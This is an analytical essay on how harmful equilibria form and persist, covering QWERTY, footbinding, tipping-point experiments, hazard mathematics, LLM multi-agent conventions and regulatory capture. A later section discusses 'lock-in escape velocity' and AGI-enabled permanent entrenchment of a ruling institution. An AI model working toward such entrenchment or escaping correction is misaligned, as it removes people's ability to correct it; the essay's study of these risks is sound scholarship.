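David's explanation starts in the late 1880s, when touch typing arrived and its pioneers adapted it to the Remington keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most employers had. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence that it was wrong included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy reported that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

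Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They gave a popular account of their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which covers these tests:

| Test | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 given further QWERTY training | Speed rose 75% on Dvorak and 28% on QWERTY |
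| General Services Administration, mid-1950s | 10 retrained on Dvorak, then compared with 10 on QWERTY | Dvorak typists took over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed; the QWERTY group then improved faster |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |

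The Navy study is a weak basis for David's claim. The Navy measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, but measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and that the professor who ran the later government test said Dvorak had conducted the Navy study himself.

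That later test was more careful, but it had only ten typists in each group, and the ten who switched to Dvorak had old habits to unlearn. Its results can help an office decide whether to retrain its staff, but they don't show which keyboard a beginner should learn. Studies of hand and finger movements are more relevant to beginners, and they find differences of only a few percentage points. So QWERTY may be slightly worse than Dvorak, but probably not by enough to justify much effort to replace it.

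Whether QWERTY won by accident is a separate question. Liebowitz and Margolis point to frequent public typing contests as evidence that rival keyboards had a fair chance and couldn't beat it. But their own examples don't entirely support this. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not use QWERTY. Frank McGurrin, the Remington champion, had won a five-minute contest the previous summer with 95.8 words a minute. These were different people in different tests, so the results don't show that the Caligraph had the better keyboard, but they do suggest that speed alone didn't decide which keyboard won. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to test several stories about the keyboard's origins, and agreed with David and Arthur that its history was path dependent.

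### Which bad outcomes count as mistakes?

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because path dependence has several meanings. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of it, using the contest between the VHS and Betamax formats for home video. Path dependence is first-degree if the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, so nobody lost anything. It is second-degree if Betamax turned out to be better but nobody could have known this when people chose. Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. In that case, someone knew or could have found out that Betamax was better, and there was a feasible way to get everyone to use it, but it didn't happen.

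Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare. In Arthur's example, if buyers know the payoffs and expect more than 30 adopters, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, people may regret that A won, but no one could have prevented it. A remediable error requires someone who knows that B is better but fails to profit from it. That person could buy the rights to B, sell it to the first users at a loss, and recover the money from later ones.

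The history of video recorders supports those who doubt that markets get stuck with inferior products. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, two years before the electronics company RCA began to sell VHS machines in the United States. VHS overtook Betamax within months, mainly because its larger cassette could record for longer. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments in which Hossain and Morgan (2009) looked for markets that would stay with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

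Arthur's reasoning is still a valid account of what can happen, and QWERTY probably did win partly because of early accidents. But QWERTY is a poor example of serious harm, and a business that owns a better alternative, such as a patented cassette, has a strong incentive to get people to switch to it. That incentive is missing when nobody owns the alternative. Nobody can buy the rights to a marriage custom, for example, or collect a fee from everyone who gains when it ends.

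Liebowitz and Margolis also count the effort of organising a switch as an ordinary cost, so they don't consider it an error to stay put when that cost exceeds the benefit. This is reasonable for judging markets, but it means that a trap can be efficient in their sense and still make the people in it miserable. The effort required can also change, since a switch that was too hard to organise by letter may be easy to organise by telephone.

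### Punishment can hold any norm in place

Someone who breaks a social norm may face other people's anger as well as the loss of compatibility that comes with leaving a popular technology. Anthropologists first studied such punishment as an explanation for cooperation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that in models based on repeated dealings alone, natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close relatives. When people can punish a cheat only by ceasing to cooperate, they harm the rest of the group too, which they can avoid if they are able to punish the cheat directly.

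Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain harmful norms as well as useful ones. Suppose each person loses 3 points a year by following a norm that benefits nobody. Anyone who breaks it is punished by the others and loses 10 points, while each punisher loses 1. Failing to punish a rule-breaker carries the same 10-point penalty. Someone who breaks the norm saves 3 points and loses 10. Someone who obeys it but won't punish a neighbour saves 1 and loses 10. Nobody gains by acting differently, so the norm survives. This result doesn't depend on what the norm requires, which could be maintaining a shared irrigation ditch or injuring one's own children.

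An outsider could easily mistake coerced obedience to such a norm for consent. When everyone obeys, nobody has to punish anyone, so the threat takes no effort to maintain and may leave no visible trace. Scott Alexander's society of electric shocks works the same way, with death as the penalty.

The model requires people to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they often do. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, cite laboratory and field evidence that people punish uncooperative strangers they will never meet again. They call this an evolutionary puzzle, since punishing harms the punisher and benefits others.

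If the norm benefits nobody, it is a coordination trap, because no one would have a reason to revive it once everyone had dropped it together. If the penalty in the example shrinks in proportion to the share of people who still punish, breaking the norm becomes worthwhile when that share falls below 30%. But a norm against cheating collapses at the same point, so weakening punishment in general may end useful norms along with harmful ones.

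### What tips a group in the laboratory

In principle, then, a norm can collapse while many people still support it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for the tipping point. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of each group and always used a different name.

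Minorities of about 25% or more of the group succeeded in changing the convention, and between 72% and 100% of the group adopted the new name. Smaller minorities failed, and in one case a single extra confederate made the difference.

A quarter of the group can defeat the other three quarters, even though the checking game needed half, because players respond to the few partners they have met recently, and a small sample can be misleading. Suppose a player changes names only if at least seven of her last twelve partners used the new one. If 15% of the group use it, this happens by chance to about one player in 1,500. If 25% use it, it happens to about one in 70. Each convert then makes the new name more common in everyone else's sample. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, longer memories raise the threshold, because longer samples are less often misleading.

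This result is encouraging for reformers, but the conditions were favourable. Both names were equally good, nobody punished those who used the wrong one, and the confederates didn't care about losing money. Real dissidents usually have more to lose, so some of them give up before others join them.

Two other experiments studied norms that had become harmful. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gradually changed participants' preferences until an established norm no longer suited them. Participants could gain from abandoning the norm but faced a penalty for acting differently from others. In 96% of cases, a simple threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept it. This happened even when participants could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.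 Most groups did abandon the norm when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The first people to abandon it tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more.

Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) asked in *Everybody's doing it* whether bad norms persist even when people know what others want. Such knowledge should help if people follow the norm because they wrongly think others support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, but not if the only problem is that nobody can abandon the norm alone. The results clearly favoured pluralistic ignorance. Bad norms were also more persistent when people's payoffs depended more on matching one another.

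These experiments tested something different from Hossain and Morgan's, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. A buyer who can see that one product is better faces an easier choice than someone who must guess what others secretly want and is penalized for guessing wrong. Both experiments on harmful norms suggest that shared knowledge is a remedy. But laboratory participants have little money at stake, none of them profits from the old norm, and everyone can trust what the experimenter announces. A ruler who benefits from a norm has good reason to keep people from learning how many others dislike it.

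### The end of footbinding

Chinese families bound the feet of young girls for roughly a thousand years, breaking the bones and leaving many women in pain for life. Imperial bans in the seventeenth century failed to stop the custom. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why it persisted. Families believed that men of good standing would not marry a woman with natural feet, so a family that stopped binding on its own would damage its daughter's prospects, even if every other family also wished the custom would end.

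In the late nineteenth century, reformers in China told people that women elsewhere did not bind their feet and explained the advantages of natural feet. They also founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was crucial because it gave members' daughters men to marry. A society only had to persuade enough families for their children to marry one another, not the whole country. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but the custom had disappeared among girls born after 1919.

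Mackie's theory explains how quickly foot-binding ended, but the pledges may not have been the only cause. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that binding kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory-made textiles made that work less valuable. If so, new technology had already reduced what families would lose by stopping. The two explanations are compatible, because the first families are easier to recruit when they have less to lose.

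### Sweden changes sides

In a working paper, Arthur imagines an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them choose one side, the rest follow, and small rewards for switching would have no effect. Sweden was in this position until 1967. Swedes drove on the left, while people in neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right.

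No Swedish driver could safely have switched from the left side of the road to the right alone, and a minority switching together would have caused deaths. So the government switched everyone at once. Early on 3 September 1967, traffic stopped, moved to the right-hand side, and started again at 5 a.m. The new rule then largely enforced itself, as one would expect when a coordination trap ends, because anyone who went back to the left would meet oncoming traffic.

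Voters had rejected the switch in a 1955 referendum, with about 83% choosing to stay on the left, but Parliament approved it anyway in 1963. Most voters evidently didn't think they were in a harmful equilibrium, or thought that leaving it wasn't worth it. A body that can move everyone at once can also move them to an arrangement they don't want, so whether this way out helps depends on the judgement of those who control it.

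### Five ways out

Sweden used joint switching, which needs an authority or an agreement that people trust. The confederates in the naming game were a committed minority, and the footbinding societies combined the two methods by starting with a minority whose members switched together. Such a minority has to survive long enough to grow, and it has the best chance when its members can benefit from one another before the majority joins. *Path Dependence*, an essay in economic history, notes that a railway track gauge becomes more valuable as more connecting lines use it. A few neighbouring lines could therefore gain from converting together, while a line that converted alone would cut itself off from the lines around it.

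Outside competition can end an inferior arrangement without any agreement among the people inside it. VHS displaced Betamax because a rival group of companies offered something buyers wanted more. Competition can also replace the people who are stuck, as when a well-run firm drives a badly run one out of business. States and regimes fall to outside rivals too, as a later section discusses. But an arrangement that covers the whole world has no outside rivals, and one that covers a whole country may be able to keep them out.

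New technology can change the payoffs so much that an established arrangement's lead no longer matters, especially if it spares people the cost of starting again. Reason gives the example of personal computers that ran DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system. Moving to an Apple Macintosh meant discarding a lot of equipment, whereas moving to Windows did not, and most users moved to Windows. But people don't always switch when new technology makes it easier. Computers let people change their keyboard layout at almost no cost apart from retraining, and few have done so.

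Generational turnover is the slowest of the five. People's skills and habits die with them, and newcomers have less invested in the old ways. In one sense, footbinding could end only through turnover, because an adult's broken bones would not return to their original shape and reformers could save only the next generation of girls. Yet typists still use QWERTY, though every typist of 1900 is dead, because each beginner faces much the same machines and employers as the last one did. Turnover therefore helps only if newcomers have different incentives or goals from the people they replace.

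### The cases that never ended

We chose most of these examples because they ended, so they could make harmful equilibria look easier to escape than they are. Suppose a hundred harmful customs begin in the same year. Half have a 2% chance of ending each year, and the other half have no chance of ending. Two hundred years later, about 49 have ended. A historian who studies only those 49 will find a way out in every case and may conclude that there always is one. That sample leaves out the 51 customs that remain, 50 of which are permanent.

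A fairer test would choose the cases before anyone knows how they turn out. Mackie provided such a case by arguing that infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting, was the same kind of convention as footbinding and could end in the same way. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea for cutting in Sudan. If families mainly copied their neighbours, cutting should have been nearly universal or nearly absent in most communities. Instead, rates varied smoothly across communities, with no sign of a tipping point. A pledge that persuades some families to stop might therefore have little effect on the rest, so success against footbinding doesn't guarantee success against other practices.

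Some inferior arrangements may go unstudied because nobody knows they are inferior. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have become better than petrol cars if engineers had worked on them as hard. Petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, and steam cars never received a century of such work, so no one can compare what they would have become with today's petrol cars.

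## Can a stable state last for ever?

In the example of the hundred customs, fifty were permanent only because their exit hazard was zero by assumption. Most real arrangements have some small chance of ending each year, because of wars, inventions and eccentric individuals. Whether an arrangement can still last for ever depends on how that chance changes over time.

### Adding up the hazard

If a regime has a constant 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Lowering the annual chance only postpones the end. At one in a million a year, the regime has about the same chance of lasting ten million years.

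Under a constant hazard, the chance of failure does not depend on age. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) reports that among even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and pigs, how long a species had existed did not affect its chance of dying out. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that a constant hazard might also fit AI agents on long tasks because a longer task has more steps, and any step can end the attempt.

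A state can be permanent only if its exit hazard falls fast enough for *H*, the hazard added up over all future time, to be finite. The chance of staying in the state through any one period is e raised to minus the hazard added up over that period. Multiplying these chances adds the exponents, so the chance of never leaving is e<sup>−*H*</sup>. The state therefore has some chance of lasting for ever if *H* is finite, but is certain to end if *H* is infinite.

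For example, suppose the regime's hazard is 1% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The first decade adds 0.1 to *H*, the second 0.05 and the third 0.025, and the total approaches 0.2. The regime therefore has a chance of e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82%, of lasting for ever. If it survives its first fifty years, that chance rises to 99.4%.

A regime can also be certain to fall eventually even if its hazard shrinks towards zero, because the hazard can still add up to infinity over time. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls more slowly, to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900, so that after *t* years it is 1/(100 + *t*). The chance of surviving is then 100/(100 + *t*), which is 9% after 1,000 years, 1% after 10,000 and 0.01% after a million.

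Lindy's law describes a hazard of this second kind. It is the observation that things that don't wear out, such as technologies, tend to have more life ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the survival curve for things whose expected remaining life is proportional to their age. If an institution follows this curve and its expected remaining life equals its age, it has a 1% chance of reaching ten times its present age and a 0.01% chance of reaching a hundred times that age. So even if old institutions are safer than young ones, that doesn't make them permanent.

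Old institutions may also look safer than they are. The average hazard of the hundred customs starts at 1% a year and falls towards zero as the fragile half disappear, even though no single custom has become safer. A long record also doesn't prove that a particular institution is safe. A constitution that has lasted 250 years could still have a yearly hazard as high as 1.2%, since about one in twenty constitutions with that hazard would last that long.

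### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how rulers might reduce their risk of losing power over time. In the essay's example, a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years uses that time to find ways to make itself very likely to hold power for 20 more, then uses those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government could start the process before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

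He doesn't put a number on "very likely", so this example assumes 95% for each spell. Because each spell is twice as long as the last, ten spells last about 10,000 years, and the government's chance of surviving them all is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%. Its chance of surviving 27 spells, which last 1.3 billion years, is 25%. If it had instead faced a 5% risk in every decade, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would have been less than one in a billion trillion.

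It still doesn't make the government permanent. The yearly hazard halves with each spell, but each spell lasts twice as long, so every spell adds the same amount to *H* (about 0.05), and *H* is infinite. For the government to have a chance of ruling for ever, the risk per spell has to shrink as well, and shrink quickly:

| Chance of losing power in each spell | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1.3 billion years | Survives for ever |
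|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| 5%, then 5/2%, 5/3%, 5/4%, and so on | 86% | 82% | 0% |
| 5%, then half as much each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the risks shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit. After 1.3 billion years, the second and third rows differ by only eight percentage points, so the difference would matter little to anyone alive in that time.

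MacAskill's argument doesn't require strict permanence, since a 25% chance of lasting more than a billion years would surely count as persistent path-dependence. A lower success rate is a bigger problem for the argument. At 80% per spell, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 11%, and the chance of surviving 1.3 billion years is 0.2%. Past governments are little guide to which rate is realistic, because none has completed more than a few such spells.

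In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process, in which a dominant institution first secures itself for a few decades and then for a few hundred years. They give one reason to expect the risk to fall from one period to the next. Much of the work of making an institution stable comes at the start, for example in setting up central enforcement of international agreements, and after that it might take little extra effort to make the institution many times more stable. They add that other factors could make each further gain harder. For the institution to have a chance of lasting for ever, its yearly hazard has to fall by more than half each time its age doubles. A later section considers whether AI could make that possible.

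### Rare mistakes and the conventions that survive them

The regime's hazard came from outside the model, but in a group of people following a convention, an exit hazard can come from the members' own mistakes and experiments. The economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob modelled this in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), as did H. Peyton Young in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). In their models, people usually choose whatever works best given what others have been doing, but sometimes choose at random. Enough random choices at the same time can carry the group out of any convention, so no convention is absorbing.

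Some conventions take more simultaneous mistakes to overturn than others. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time in the convention that is hardest to leave. Economists call such a convention stochastically stable.

The stochastically stable convention can be the worse one. In the first version of the checking game, ten organisations each have a one-in-ten chance of making a stray choice in any year. Ending universal skipping takes six stray checks in the same year, which happens about once in 6,800 years. Ending universal checking takes six stray lapses in the same year, which is just as rare. Over a very long period, the group therefore spends half its time in each state, even though the payoff is 7 for checking and 5 for skipping.

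If the payoff of a lone skipper among checkers rises from 4 to 6, both states remain equilibria, with payoffs of 7 for universal checking and 5 for universal skipping. But an organisation now does better by checking only if more than three-quarters of the others check. Three lapses in a year are enough to end universal checking, and this happens about once in 14 years. Ending universal skipping takes eight stray checks, and this happens about once in 2.7 million years. The group therefore spends more than 99.999% of its time in the worse state. If stray choices become ten times rarer, the two waits lengthen to about 9,000 years and 230 trillion years, and the group spends an even larger share of its time in the worse state.

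These results assume that mistakes are independent, but reformers try to coordinate departures from a convention. The societies against footbinding got many families to abandon the custom together, which independent mistakes would hardly ever have achieved. Stochastic stability is therefore a better guide to how conventions change when people act independently than when they organise.

The results also assume that the chance of a mistake does not fall towards zero. Suppose the chance of a stray check in the original game is 10% in the first year, 5% in the fourth and 1% in the hundredth, falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the year number. Every organisation will still keep trying checks for ever, but the chance that six of them ever do so in the same year is about 0.02%. This is because the chance of escape in any year depends roughly on the sixth power of the chance of a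 stray check, so it shrinks much faster, and the yearly chances add up to a finite total. A harmful equilibrium can therefore be almost certain to become permanent even though all its members continue to dissent from time to time.

### How size changes the wait

Random choices matter less in large groups because they tend to cancel out. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using language models that played a naming game. Agents met in pairs, each proposed one of two words, and they scored points if the words matched. They started with empty memories and remembered only their last few encounters. In small groups, early luck could decide which word won. Above a certain size, all the groups that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the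 model and the words.

Flint and colleagues treat full agreement as an absorbing state, one the group can't leave, because every agent then remembers only one word. The simulations stopped once a group agreed, so they don't show whether any agent would later have proposed the other word. A language model assigns each possible word a probability, which may be tiny without being zero. Some of these states could therefore be metastable, with a chance of leaving at any given time that is too small to notice.

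For the conformity experiment described earlier, it is possible to calculate the wait. There, an agent's chance of choosing an opinion depended on conformity β, the model's own bias *h*, and the collective opinion *m*. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, study magnets that follow the same rule. They show that the average wait for an escape grows roughly as e<sup>*CN*</sup>, where *N* is the number of agents and *C* is the height of a barrier. To find the barrier, one compares the values of this function at the trapped state and at the tipping point:

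*U*(*m*) = *m* artanh *m* + ½ ln(1 − *m*²) − β(*m*²/2 + *hm*)

The group spends most of its time where *U* is low, and *U* corresponds to height in the picture of a ball in a valley. The first two terms reflect the number of ways to divide the agents between the two opinions, and the last reflects conformity and bias.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, *U* is −0.137 at the trapped state (*m* = −0.93) and 0.020 at the tipping point (*m* = −0.20). The barrier is the difference, about 0.158 per agent. For 50 agents, the exponent is 7.9 and e<sup>7.9</sup> is about 2,600. For 500 agents, the exponent is 78.8 and e<sup>78.8</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup>. To reach the tipping point, support has to rise from about 2 agents to 20 in the smaller group and from about 17 to 200 in the larger one, though at every step the next change is more likely to reduce support than increase it.

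The exponential gives only the order of magnitude. Adding up the exact chances for 50 agents gives an average wait of about 48,000 rounds, where a round is one update per agent on average. This is about 18 times the exponential, and that ratio hardly changes with the number of agents, so 500 agents would wait about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> rounds. At one round per second, 50 agents would escape in about 13 hours on average, and 500 agents in about 10<sup>28</sup> years.

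*Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) proves, for a more general version of the model, that the exit hazard is practically constant in large groups. A group that has been trapped for a million rounds is about as likely to escape in the next round as one that has just become trapped. In *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (2019), not every agent sees every other, because each pair is linked at random with a fixed probability. The average wait is still nearly the same as in a fully connected group with a proportionately weaker pull between members.

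### When is a metastable state permanent in practice?

With an exponent of 79, the state looks practically permanent, but the exponent is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table shows how the exponential factor changes with small changes in conformity and bias.

| Conformity β | Bias *h* | Barrier per agent | Factor for 50 agents | Factor for 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 2,600 | 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> |
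| 2 | 0.2 | 0.039 | 7 | 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 2 | 3,500 |

If conformity fell from 2 to 1.5 as the group grew from 50 agents to 500, the larger group would escape about as easily as the smaller one. The evidence on whether conformity falls as groups grow is mixed. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either. They found that conformity weakened in large groups for most models, and estimated that groups running Llama 3 70B would stop reaching full agreement in a reasonable time beyond about 30 agents, and groups running GPT-4o beyond about 80. In the 2026 experiment on opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity stayed level or rose between 20 agents and 500. This experiment tested newer models on more meaningful choices, so its result is probably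 the better guide to how AI agents choose between real opinions. But it covered only three models and three pairs of opinions, which is too little to support an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> years.

Such an estimate also covers only one way out, in which enough agents switch opinions together by chance. When a state has several independent ways out, their hazards add. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the operator replaces the model or clears the list of opinions. The total hazard is then 10% a year, and the trap lasts ten years on average, whether the agents alone would have taken 10<sup>28</sup> years or 10<sup>50</sup>. A new model with a bias above the critical value of 0.27 would end the trap within a few rounds.

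A metastable state is therefore permanent for practical purposes if the hazards from all the ways out add up to much less than 1 over the period that matters. If the total is 0.1, the state has about a 90% chance of outlasting the period, and if it is 0.7, the chance is about even. Different people care about different periods. A trap with a hazard of 0.1% a year will probably outlast everyone now living in it, but it has only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

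A stable state would need an extremely small hazard to last as long as writers on lock-in have in mind. Finnveden and colleagues think that a stable civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth, and that a society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, a society would need an average hazard below 0.7 in a trillion per year. Nobody could establish such a low hazard by observing institutions, since even a million years without a failure would be consistent with a hazard millions of times larger. Establishing it would take an argument that covers every way the state could end. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified and excluded every way an AI system's values might drift.

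They don't claim that any society could last for ever, because usable resources will eventually run out. Whether a state could be strictly permanent may therefore not matter in practice. Even if the cumulative hazard would be infinite over endless time, it can still be very small over the lifetime of the stars.

### Will every society settle into a stable state eventually?

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. If the chance is 0.1% a year, for instance, the society is 99.995% likely to enter one within 10,000 years.

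Entering a state is not the same as staying in it. If a society can also leave, the long-run share of its time that it spends in the stable state is the yearly chance of entry divided by the sum of the chances of entry and exit. With an entry chance of 0.1%, the results are:

| Yearly chance of exit | Long-run share of time in the stable state |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99% |
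| 0% | 100% |

The conclusion holds only if exit from a stable state is much rarer than entry into one. Finnveden and colleagues include this condition in their definition, since they call a feature of the world "very stable" only if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. Their argument is valid on that definition, but it can't show that any state is that stable. They rely on their case about AGI to show that such states are possible.

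The yearly chance of entering a stable state must also not fall too quickly. As with exits, if the yearly chances add up to a finite total, the society may never enter one. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states became permanently very unlikely, this would suggest that some stabilisation had already happened. That seems right, but some stabilisation of this kind would be welcome. A society that reliably stopped anyone from entrenching themselves would count as partly stabilised, and it would be the opposite of an uncorrectable harmful equilibrium.

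The argument also doesn't establish which stable state a society would reach. If all of them were absorbing, the odds of ending up in each one would depend only on how easily the society could enter it. If the society can leave them, however rarely, how long each one lasts also matters. Suppose a society enters a harmful state a third as often as a good one, but the harmful state lasts ten times as long. The harmful state will then account for 77% of the time the society spends in the two states.

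## How are regulators, auditors and other checks captured?

An outside operator can free a group of trapped AI agents long before chance would. People in a harmful arrangement often depend on similar help from regulators, courts, auditors or newspapers. Anyone who profits from the arrangement therefore has a reason to influence these outsiders. Capture means making a corrective mechanism serve those it should be correcting.

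### Five steps that all have to work

To correct a harm, somebody has to notice it, trace its cause, decide on a remedy, carry it out, and check the result. Suppose a factory poisons a town's river. Doctors notice that many children are ill, and a laboratory traces the illness to a solvent in the water. A regulator decides to require a filter, inspectors make the factory install it, and later tests show whether the solvent has gone.

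The factory doesn't have to control all five steps. If it funds the only laboratory, and the laboratory reports that the cause is unclear, an honest regulator has no grounds to order anything. Even if the laboratory is honest, the factory can install a useless filter, as long as nobody tests the water afterwards.

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, the whole correction works 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). If the factory reduces one step's success rate to 10%, the figure falls to under 7%. With one attempt a year, the average wait for a correction rises from under two years to about fifteen. If one step never works, the correction never happens, however well the other four work.

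Most towns have more than one way to get a harm corrected, since parents can sue and a newspaper can pay for its own tests. Extra checks help a lot if they fail independently, but much less if they rely on the same source. In the table, each checker misses the harm 20% of the time. In the last column, all of them use the factory's own measurements, which hide the harm 15% of the time, and each checker adds a few mistakes of its own.

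| Number of checkers | All miss the harm, if independent | All miss the harm, if they share the factory's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 15.0% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so nobody can tell from one checker's record whether adding others will help. Sharing funders or staff causes the same problem. If every laboratory depends on contracts from factories, each has the same reason to avoid unfavorable findings.

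Adding checks can weaken oversight if the firm can choose which one applies to it. Suppose each auditor independently has a 10% chance of being lenient. A firm assigned one auditor has a 10% chance of getting a lenient one, but a firm that can pick from ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes banks that picked their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator.

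### Why a small group can beat the public

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), tried to explain why industries so often get their way in a democracy, where other voters far outnumber them. One of his examples was the US quota on oil imports, which added $5 billion or more a year to what Americans paid for petroleum products, or roughly $25 for each of about 200 million people. To save that $25 a year, anyone who wanted to fight the quota had to learn how it worked, find allies and campaign, with almost no chance of changing the result. The oil companies had enough at stake to pay people to work on the issue full time.

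Politicians respond to this difference. Stigler imagines a representative who refuses special favours to ten large industries. Each industry will work to elect someone more obliging, but the voters she has protected from ten small losses will not rally behind her, because hardly any of them know about all ten. The small size of each loss mainly affects whether voters decide to act, but it also makes the loss hard to notice.

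Stigler argued that a powerful industry will usually prefer a bar on new competitors to a subsidy. He thought the oil industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash as attractive as the quota, but new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share of the cash. This preference affects how long harm lasts, because outside competition is one way inferior arrangements end. A captured regulator that controls entry fails to correct the industry and also keeps out rivals who might have corrected it.

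Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The effect of good roads could also reflect a concern for road safety and upkeep rather than railway influence, since heavy trucks damage weak roads. Stigler then tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

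From this Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A fiftieth-anniversary appraisal in ProMarket praises the article but calls this conclusion an overclaim. The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

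The public sometimes wins against industry. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe how the national press reported on the toxic waste at Love Canal, and Congress then passed the Superfund law of 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections. They also cite the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, whose case studies suggest that consumers and other scattered groups organise far more often than Stigler's theory implies.

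### Jobs, information and outlook

An industry can also influence regulators through their careers. A regulator who hopes to work for the industry one day has a reason to please it, even without a deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) compares this with bribery, which requires an explicit agreement that a whistleblower can expose. A regulator hoping for a job only has to see how the industry has treated earlier regulators who favored it. Ordinary anti-corruption rules do little against this because there is no agreement to discover.

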